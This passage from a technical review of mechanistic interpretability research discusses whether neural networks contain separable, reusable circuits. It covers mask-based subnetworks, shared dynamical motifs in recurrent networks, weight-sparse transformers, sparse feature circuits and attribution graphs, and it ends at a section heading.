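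A control experiment shows why the deletions matter more than the candidates' own scores. Lepori and colleagues trained masks on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still found candidates that performed one check and not the other, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a way of training a network. But deleting these candidates reduced performance on both checks to chance in a random ResNet50, and often damaged the wrong check in a random BERT-Small.

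However, the comparison with random networks was not quite even. For each trained network, the team tried 24 mask settings and kept the one that gave the widest gap after deletion. They then reused those settings on the random networks. The results are good evidence that some trained networks can be split cleanly, but weaker evidence about how cleanly a typical mask would split them.

Pretraining BERT-Small on general text made deletions separate the checks more reliably and made the results depend less on the random seed. Pretraining ResNet50 on unlabelled pictures from the same puzzles made no clear difference. One possible reason is that detecting whether a noun is singular is useful in many ways when processing general text, whereas the pictures offered no comparable variety.

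Each of these networks learned only one combined task, so the experiment tests specificity and separability but provides little evidence about reuse. Csordás and colleagues had earlier found separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication, but their results on reuse were discouraging, because a subnetwork found on one portion of a compositional dataset often failed on another.

### One memory for several tasks

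Reuse is easier to study in a network that performs many related tasks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained small recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, on 15 tasks from neuroscience. In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a direction on a circle, holds it after the stimulus disappears, and then responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it must respond in the opposite direction. A separate input indicates which task to perform.

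Leaving out noise, the state $h$ of such a network changes according to

$$\tau \frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \sigma(W_{\text{rec}}\,h + W_{\text{in}}\,u + b),$$

where $u$ is the input, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $\tau$ sets the speed. While the input stays constant, the state may approach a fixed point, where the right-hand side is zero and nothing changes any more. To remember a direction, the trained networks formed an approximate ring of fixed points. The state settles somewhere on the ring, and its position there stores the direction. Driscoll and colleagues call such a structure, together with the activity around it, a dynamical motif.

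They needed a way to tell whether two tasks use the same ring or merely similar ones. Their method was to blend the inputs of tasks $A$ and $B$,

$$u_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,u_A + \alpha\,u_B,$$

and to follow the fixed points as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1 in small steps. If one task's ring slides smoothly into the other's, they count it as a single ring. If the relevant fixed point suddenly jumps to a distant place, the tasks use different motifs.

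MemoryPro and MemoryAnti shared a ring. The stimulus sent the network's state towards different fixed points in the two tasks, but both then used the same memory and response mechanisms, much like a program calling one routine with two different arguments. Two tasks that required sorting stimuli into categories also shared a decision boundary, but a delayed response in the opposite direction to the stimulus and an immediate response in the same direction as the stimulus shared no motif. Driscoll and colleagues note that they blended inputs only along a straight line, so another path might connect motifs that look separate.

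Silencing groups of units gave independent support. The team grouped units by the task phases in which their activity varied most. Silencing one group harmed only the tasks with a delayed response, and silencing another disrupted "anti" responses while barely changing the dynamics of "pro" responses. These networks nearly pass the tests of both reuse and specificity, which is rare.

The groups lined up with individual units only when the units could not take negative values. In networks without that restriction, similar groups appeared in the correlations between task phases but were spread across directions that mixed many units.

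Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so saving space is probably not the only reason for sharing, although it was the main one in the theoretical arguments about dimensions. According to The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, a network that had trained on related tasks reused its motifs for a new task, whereas a network without relevant training had difficulty with it.

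The setting was favourable because the researchers built the 15 tasks from common phases and gave the network an explicit signal for each task. Kanaka Rajan, a neurobiologist at Harvard who was not an author, told The Transmitter that it is unclear what role motifs would play in more natural settings.

### Combining circuits for string operations

Mondorf and colleagues brought the question to transformers, and tested composition directly. They trained one model with about 58 million weights on ten operations on strings, in which each prompt names the operation. Six of them take a single string. For the string A B C D, they give:

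| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The other four take two strings. *Append* and *prepend* join them in opposite orders, and *remove_first* and *remove_second* each discard one. The model was at least 94% accurate on the single-string operations and between 83% and nearly 100% accurate on the two-string ones.

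The team trained a mask to find the circuit for each operation, as Lepori and colleagues had done, but masked the neurons' outputs instead of the weights. They fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average output over examples of that operation. They checked the method on four small transformers that a compiler had built from written programs, so the correct circuits were known, and it recovered every neuron in them.

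Each circuit reproduced the full model's behaviour on its own operation with a faithfulness of at least 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Copy* had the smallest circuit and *prepend* the largest, with 39% of the neuron outputs. The circuits for *echo*, *repeat* and *swap* could also copy, and the one for *repeat* did so correctly 90% of the time. The *copy* circuit could not perform the other operations. We would expect this if *copy* were a subroutine inside larger programs, because those programs would also need parts that *copy* lacks.

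Averages over whole strings can make circuits look more interchangeable than they are. The *copy* circuit scored 0.64 for faithfulness on *swap*, because the two operations differ only at the ends of the string. At the positions where they differ, it scored 0.01 and kept copying even though the prompt specified a swap. Freezing all the neurons outside the circuit at values typical of copying may have contributed to this.

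The overlap between circuits was a poor predictor of what they could do. Most pairs shared 20% to 30% of their combined neurons. The *reverse*, *swap* and *shift* circuits overlapped more, at 36% to 42%, but they were worse than others at performing operations besides their own.

Some overlap would also arise by chance. The *copy* circuit kept about 13% of the neuron outputs and the *repeat* circuit about 20%, and two random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 9% on the same measure. Even unrelated circuits would probably overlap more than that, because circuits concentrate in the same parts of the network. The *copy* circuit, for example, uses most of the attention from the output to the input and almost none of the decoder's other parts. Any two circuits that rely on this attention will share neurons there, even if they use those neurons for different purposes.

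Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits, keeping every neuron in either circuit. The table gives the accuracy of each circuit alone and of the merged circuit.

| Circuits merged | Tested on | First alone | Second alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat + reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| swap + repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| swap + reverse | shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| repeat + reverse | copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
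| swap + reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| reverse + echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |
| swap + repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |

The best result is in the first row, where two circuits that could barely echo separately did so 78% of the time once merged. This makes rough sense, because a model that copied A B C D forwards and then began to reverse it would produce D next, which is the echo. But merging often destroyed an ability that one of the circuits already had, whereas an ordinary subroutine keeps working when another is present. Adding the *swap* circuit to the *repeat* circuit reduced accuracy on *repeat* from 86% to zero.

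The merged circuits may also have improved simply because they restore more of the full model, which can perform all ten operations. The second row is some evidence for this. No sequence of swaps and repeats can reverse a string of four or more letters, because *repeat* makes the string longer and *swap* exchanges only its ends. Unless the whole gain came from shorter strings, the merged circuit was doing something that can't be predicted from the functions of its parts. A useful control would be to merge a circuit with a random set of neurons as large as the second circuit.

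The circuits depend on the method too. When Mondorf and colleagues froze neurons at zero instead of at their average values, they found noticeably different circuits for the same operations. Repeating the original procedure with new random seeds gave the same circuit each time, but that consistency doesn't necessarily mean the circuit is the only correct one.

### Transformers with very few connections

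Researchers use masks to look for separate parts in a network whose training did not keep them separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead discouraged mixing during training. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels (single entries of the residual stream), which limited how much the model could spread a concept over many channels.

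They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to end a string. For each task they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the correct answer. They removed a node by fixing its value at its average over the training data. A node is a single neuron, attention channel, or point where a part reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes.

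Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same training loss. The sparse model's circuits were also necessary for their tasks, since removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to trace completely. It relies on an attention head, which compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position and copies a *value* from the position where the two match best.

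1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, single or double. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the end of the string attends to the mark that opened it.
3. The same head uses the second neuron's output as its value. It copies a positive number if the string opened with a double mark and a negative number if it opened with a single one.
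4. The sign of that number determines which mark the model writes.

Finding the mark and identifying its type are thus separate jobs, and the head combines their results. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them, so the same parts may well do something else on other text. Gao and colleagues examined the nodes across all the training data and found that only some kept exactly the same meaning.

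A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel is active at each opening bracket, and a head averages this channel over all the text so far to estimate how deeply the list is nested. Another head normally gives nearly all its attention to a "sink" that contributes nothing. It attends to the text only when the estimate is high enough, and the model then writes two brackets.

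The circuit counts open brackets by averaging over tokens, so Gao and colleagues predicted that it would fail on long lists. If a nested list has opened two brackets and a flat one has opened one, their averages after 10 tokens are 0.2 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0.15 tells them apart. After 20 tokens the nested list's average has also fallen to 0.1, and the circuit treats it as flat. The complete model, with nothing removed, made this mistake on long lists. The team could also make it treat a flat list as nested by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Predicting new failures of the complete model is much stronger evidence for the circuit than reproducing the answers used to find it.

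This circuit is less self-contained than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simple description leaves out parts with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues removed some parts by hand that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate, and they warn that this can hide superposition. They chose the circuits they studied closely because those circuits seemed simple.

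They acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the strictest standard of faithfulness. Under that standard, any two values of a node that supposedly mean the same thing should be interchangeable, and an irrelevant node should be able to take any value it has during training. Freezing a node at its average tests only one value. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results and presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's true computations. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* addresses a related problem, that a part can have different functions on different text, and tests whether individual weights make sense over the whole training distribution.

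Small circuits are also not evidence of reuse. Gao and colleagues' main measure is the average number of edges per task, which does not show whether tasks share a part.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse training shows that a network will learn compact solutions when pushed strongly enough toward sparsity. It cannot show that ordinary large models, which are trained without that pressure, separate into parts in the same way. The dense models in the comparison needed circuits 16 times larger, which suggests, if anything, that they do not. But the comparison counted neurons and channels, so it would miss parts that are separable only along directions.

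Researchers also cannot simply replace large models with sparse ones. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they do not expect the method to reach the most capable models. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists unstable training and poor scalability as limitations.

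Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models behave alike. They predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random seeds. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long nested lists. This suggests that they too average over the text, but any mechanism that averages would fail in this way, whether or not its parts were separate.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model more directly with "bridges". They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a pair of simple maps before every attention and MLP block to translate activations between the two models. Training rewarded accurate translation and also rewarded matching the dense model's output when a computation switched from one model to the other partway through.

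They then changed one channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. In one test, the channel encoded the type of quotation mark. The team gave both models a string that opened with a double mark and set the channel to its value for a single mark. The translated change sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

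These tests show that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark and that this direction affects its output, but not that the model computes the type with two neurons and an attention head. Both models must represent the same information at each bridge, but they can compute it differently between bridges. The tests are also preliminary, covering two tasks and models with four layers.

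Another approach starts from a trained model and makes only its attention sparse. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to every possible connection between two tokens, then continued training to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss below a set limit. In GPT-2, 0.22% of the connections remained open, which is fewer than ten per head in a text of 64 tokens. In OLMo-7B, which has seven billion weights, 0.44% remained open. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo-7B.

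Circuits for specific tasks then needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between components. Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. This evidence comes from models closer to those people use, but the extra training changed the weights, and a model can keep nearly the same loss while changing how it computes its answers. The small circuits might have existed in the original model, hidden among redundant connections, or the extra training might have created them. To tell which, researchers have to study the original model without retraining it, either by tracing its computation through learned latents or by splitting its weights into subcomponents.

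## Tracing circuits through learned features in language models

Researchers can trace circuits through latents without changing a model's weights. They estimate how the latents affect one another, then alter some latents inside the original model and check whether its output changes as predicted. These tests provide the most direct evidence available that latents are units of computation.

### Finding a circuit made of latents

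*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-step method to trace circuits in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, and in Google's larger Gemma-2-2B.

1. *Rewrite the activations.* An SAE at each attention layer, MLP block and point in the residual stream splits the activation $x$ into a reconstruction from latents, $\hat{x}$, and an error term, $\epsilon$:

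$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon .$$

Because the error term stays in, the sum is exact and the model behaves as before.

2. *Score each latent.* The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number $m$ that measures the behaviour, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Activation patching would give each latent's effect on $m$ exactly, but would need a separate run for every latent. A gradient estimates all the effects together:

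$$\text{score} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $a$ is the latent's strength on each prompt. If a latent for plural nouns has strength 0 on "teacher" and 4 on "teachers", and each unit of strength raises $m$ by 0.5, its score is 2. The slope can change between the two values, so Marks and colleagues average it over ten points along the way.

3. *Keep the highest scores.* Latents and error terms whose average score passes a threshold become the nodes of the circuit. A similar calculation selects the connections between them.

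4. *Test the circuit by ablation.* The researcher fixes everything outside the circuit $C$ at its average value and computes the faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node averaged. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone restores the full behaviour.

### Subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tried this on sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject, sometimes across intervening words. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do". About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's. When the team used neurons instead of latents, they needed about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. Ablating a few nodes of the latent circuits destroyed the models' ability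 to do the task, whereas the neuron circuits required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma to do the same damage.

These counts make the latents look somewhat better than they are, because an error term counts as one node even though it is a whole vector and may contain anything the SAE missed. In the 2024 version of their paper, Marks and colleagues reported that the errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. Removing the residual-stream errors from the circuits badly disrupted the models, though removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), as its title indicates, disputes that neurons are such a poor choice of unit, and a later section discusses this dispute.

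The team interpreted smaller versions of the circuits, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both have a faithfulness of 0.21, so the mechanisms described here account for about a fifth of the models' performance. In "The girl that the teacher sees", some latents detect that "girl" is singular, and one path runs from them to latents that promote singular verbs. A second path uses latents that detect where the inserted clause begins and ends, and carries the noun's number to the end of the clause, where the verb comes next. Gemma also has latents that stay active from a noun to the end of its phrase and track its number.

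There is some reuse here. The circuit for agreement across a relative clause overlaps substantially with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars". It overlaps less with the circuits for simple sentences and for verbs inside the clause. (How specific feature circuits are to their tasks is a question for a later section.)

Marks and colleagues also found an example that looks like composition. They sorted a large body of text into clusters of similar predictions, and one cluster contained numbered sequences. If a text has "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Step 3", each followed by some text, the model should predict "4" after the next "Step". One latent detects that "3" followed an earlier "Step" and copies information from it, while another promotes the successor of a number, but neither alone is enough to produce "4". The team generated thousands of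 such circuits automatically, but they say that evaluating them is an open problem.

### Removing gender from a classifier

If latents are separable, a researcher should be able to delete a model's information about one subject and keep the rest. Marks and colleagues tested this with a method called SHIFT. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right answer perfectly. They then found the circuit behind each classifier, which had 67 latents in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. A person inspected every latent and judged 55 and 43 of them, respectively, irrelevant to profession. One, for example, promoted words associated with women. The team set the irrelevant latents to zero and, in a second version, also retrained the last layer of the classifier on the same biased data.

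The table gives percentage accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers match gender, so 50 is ideal.

| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
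| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Removing neurons instead | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The retrained classifiers provide the strongest evidence. They hardly used gender even though it still perfectly predicted profession in their training data, so the deletion must have removed most of the gender information that a classifier could easily pick up. Deleting neurons worked less well, even though the team used the balanced labels to choose them, because the neurons that mattered most for gender were also useful for profession.

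The comparison is not entirely fair to neurons, however, because the team removed the same number of neurons as latents. A neuron circuit for the same behaviour is usually far larger, so removing the neurons was a smaller intervention. As a control, the team also removed randomly chosen latents. This changed almost nothing, but a random latent is rarely active on any given biography. Removing random members of the same circuit would have been a harder test.

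### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build their circuits from transcoders instead of SAEs. Their version is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A latent in a CLT reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell}$ holds the latents at layer $\ell$, the reconstructed MLP output is

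$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are meant to shorten circuits in which a model represents the same thing repeatedly. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen. The CLT replaced this chain with latents in the first layer.

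Replacing every MLP block with the CLT gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy tokens and found that, for an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for transcoders on the small model Qwen3-0.6B, but on a narrow set of task prompts, so the difference between the two figures does not measure progress.

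To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues copy the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream from the original model's run on that prompt, and add an error term wherever the CLT is inaccurate. The resulting model matches the original exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right.

Freezing the attention patterns makes the direct influence of one latent on another linear. The contribution of latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

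$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them. The input to $t$ is the sum of these contributions, which form the edges of an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar latents by hand into "supernodes".

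### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using a CLT with 30 million latents. In one example, the model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, or first worked out that the state was Texas.

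The attribution graph contains two routes to "Austin". In the longer one, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" latents together activate latents that promote "Austin". The other route runs more directly from Dallas to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in the model itself. Inhibiting the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but left the "say a capital" latents largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" latents made it write something other than a capital. They also swapped the middle step by suppressing the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activating the California latents from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

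The swap is good evidence of composition, because the later steps used a state from another prompt and found its capital, as a subroutine would with a new argument. Swapping in places that are not US states required a stronger intervention. The units are also groups of latents that people assembled, and the interventions set latents to negative multiples of their normal strength, which the model would not produce by itself. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually tried several layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect. This makes the size of an effect less informative than how the answer changed, but it would not easily explain why the model gave the right capital.

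### An addition latent outside arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, and another works out its last digit using latents that resemble entries in an addition table. For example, one latent is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. Before its threshold, a latent's input $p$ is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant. It follows that

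$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4).$$

A latent's pre-activations for $1+4$ and $2+3$ have the same total as those for $1+3$ and $2+4$. If the first two both exceed the threshold, at least one of the others must too, so no latent can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step without also responding to $1+3$ or $2+4$. An intermediate layer of table entries solves the problem.

The "6 and 9" latent is also active on text that contains no sum. In one citation of the journal *Polymer*, the volume number is 36, and the model has to predict the year. The year is the volume number plus the year before the journal's founding, which ends in 9, so the latent is active and the answer ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 and 9" latents with "9 and 9" latents, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The latent is also active in a table of astronomical measurements that start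 at minute 6 and last between 38 and 39 minutes, where the next number is 45.

This is the closest that any attribution graph comes to a subroutine. The latent performs one function in two dissimilar tasks, and substituting another entry from the table changes the result as expected from that function. The citation graph also contains five kinds of latent found in plain sums. However, nobody checked whether removing the latent affects text that requires no addition, so its specificity is untested. Some interventions also give less predictable results. When the team suppressed latents for a final 6 in $36+59$, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing those for a final 9 gave 91, although by the same logic the answer should have been 92.

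A subroutine should also return a value without determining how that value is used. In $(4+5) \times 3$, the latents for $4+5$ push the model towards writing "9" by default. Other latents detect that a multiplication remains, and the model uses the 9 as an intermediate result and writes 27.

### Planning a word in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the team injected a chosen word at the line break of 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

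In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen define two requirements for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that fit it (backward planning). Predicting the future word from the activations is not enough, because that would be possible even for a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6.

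One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is about to write "accountant" should write "an" first. The largest model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Smaller models often had information about the coming word but failed to make the earlier words agree with it, which led to phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

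In the largest model, latents for the planned word "accountant" activated latents that promote "an". Setting such planning latents to zero made a correct "an" less likely but had almost no effect on "a". On prompts where a model had failed, multiplying the planning latents' strength by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, while multiplying random active latents did not help. These interventions had much weaker effects when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other latents, so the planning latents also depended on intermediate steps.

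The "accountant" latents also respond to the word in ordinary text, so they do not seem to be specific to planning. The model apparently uses one representation both to recognise a word and to prepare for it, which is modest evidence of reuse. This evidence does not extend to poetry. The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half of their couplets but seldom planned far ahead, so the planning that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku may not be common.

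### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are drawn from these successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model does.

One reason for the failures is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not how an attention head found the right word, which is the interesting part. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the answer.

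Another reason is reconstruction error. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B-Base and released it that November. The transcoder improves on the alternatives it was compared with, but it leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, and roughly 40% in the middle layers that are hardest to reconstruct. A graph can show that an error term influenced the answer, but not what the error contains.

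Even where the reconstruction is good, single latents may be too narrow to correspond to subroutines. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, whereas a programmer would expect one routine for writing the word. Latents also became narrower as the dictionary grew. Grouping latents into supernodes gets around this problem, but the researcher has to decide which latents belong together, and different members may be active on different prompts.

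Conversely, several latents may do the same job. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that ablating a single latent usually has no effect in CLTs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. On average, only about 185 latents had any effect in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. This makes it hard to claim that each latent is a module, though groups of latents could still be modular.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second of ablating the first. Predictions were reasonably accurate for the layer just after an intervention, but errors compounded and made predictions many layers later much worse. Short paths through a graph are therefore more reliable than long ones.

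### The same output by a different route

A transcoder could reconstruct an MLP block perfectly and still compute its output in another way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs correctly learns these two terms for each input. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 in the rest, much more common than chance. The transcoder learned a new latent that detects this whole input and outputs the whole answer. The original layer contains nothing equivalent, but the new latent lets the transcoder handle this input with one active latent instead of three.

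If we lower the first entry slightly, only the first output of the real layer falls, whereas in the transcoder the new latent weakens and contributes less to all three outputs. Olah found that penalising such differences in response during training removed the false latent in this example. He presents the work as preliminary and notes that in a model with superposition, some of these sensitivities are themselves interference, which a good transcoder should not copy.

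CLTs have a further incentive to depart from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small network that computes a logical function in several steps, and shows that a CLT can replace the steps with direct links from input to output. The sparsity penalty encourages this. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, an active latent costs

$$\lambda \tanh(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert\, a),$$

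where $W_{\text{dec}}$ joins together everything the latent writes to all layers. Suppose that $c$, $a$ and the length of one output vector are all 1. A latent that writes to one layer then costs about $0.76\lambda$. Giving it a second output vector of the same length, for a later layer, increases the total length to $\sqrt{2}$ and the cost to about $0.89\lambda$. Using a separate latent for the later layer would double the cost to $1.52\lambda$. It is therefore cheaper for an early latent to anticipate a later step than for another latent to perform it.

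The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained shows signs of this. Its early layers use more latents than their difficulty would suggest, while its last layer averages fewer than one active latent per token. The evidence that such shortcuts mislead researchers in real language models is still preliminary, and consists of cases where ordinary transcoders and CLTs imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

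This bias probably does not undermine the main result about Dallas. A CLT that skips steps would tend to miss the Texas latents rather than add false ones, and the swap to California changed the original model's answer. The evidence for the shortcut from Dallas to Austin is weaker, because a CLT might have produced part of that shortcut by compressing two steps into one.

### Latents that switch on and off

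An attribution graph is also computed with a fixed set of active latents. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tests whether that set stays fixed in SAEs with a TopK rule, which gives every latent a score, keeps the $k$ highest and sets the rest to zero. In one pair of SAEs on neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, $k$ is 16 out of 32,768 latents. Li set one active latent to zero and checked which latents the SAE one layer later selected. Across five public pairs of SAEs, the selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases. An ordinary attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it misses all these changes.

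Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every latent's score and then selects the top $k$ again. On the Pythia-70M pair, the median error in the predicted change to the latents' strengths fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

A better prediction of the latents did not give a better prediction of the model in this test. Li inserted the predicted latents back into Pythia-70M and measured how well they predicted the intervention's effect on subject-verb agreement. The ordinary graph had an average error of 0.146. The margin graph's error was 0.285, which is worse than the 0.237 from predicting no effect.

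For example, suppose an activation consists of three perpendicular directions with strengths 3, 1.02 and 1.00, and the SAE keeps the top two, leaving the third in the error term. If an intervention lowers the second strength to 0.99, the activation barely changes, but the SAE drops the second latent and selects the third.

The margin graph predicts this switch correctly. But if we insert its latents into the model and keep the old error term, the second direction disappears and the third appears twice, once as a latent and once in the error, so the strengths become 3, 0 and 2.00. The ordinary graph wrongly keeps the second latent at 0.99 and leaves the third direction in the error term, but the resulting strengths of 3, 0.99 and 1.00 match the model's state exactly.

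In Li's measurements, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in the latents' strengths. Translated back into the residual stream, their combined change was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's own activation, and a change in the error term cancelled the excess. So when a latent switches on after an intervention, the SAE may only have moved part of the activation from its error term to its list of latents, without the model having started to do anything new.

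How often this happens depends on the type of SAE. For the same two layers of one Pythia model, the ordinary graph had a median error of 0.794 with TopK SAEs and 0.075 with ReLU SAEs, which have no such cutoff. The CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained use a third rule, JumpReLU, in which a latent jumps from zero to its threshold value when it becomes active. Li did not test JumpReLU, so the size of the problem in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs is unknown.

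Longer chains are even more fragile. Li predicted an intervention's effect two layers later by translating the change into latents at the middle layer and back again. The error was 0.884 with the ordinary graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. When Li followed the change through the residual stream and used latents only at the end, the error was 0.053. If the latents were the model's own intermediate results, they would carry the effect from one layer to the next, but here most of the prediction was lost once the calculation left out the error term.

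## Case studies of one mechanism used for several tasks

Researchers can also look for reuse without training a dictionary. They work out how a model's attention heads and neurons perform one task, then check whether the same components do the same job in another. This avoids the reconstruction errors of SAEs and transcoders, and has produced some of the best candidates for subroutines in ordinary language models.

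### Choosing a name and choosing a colour

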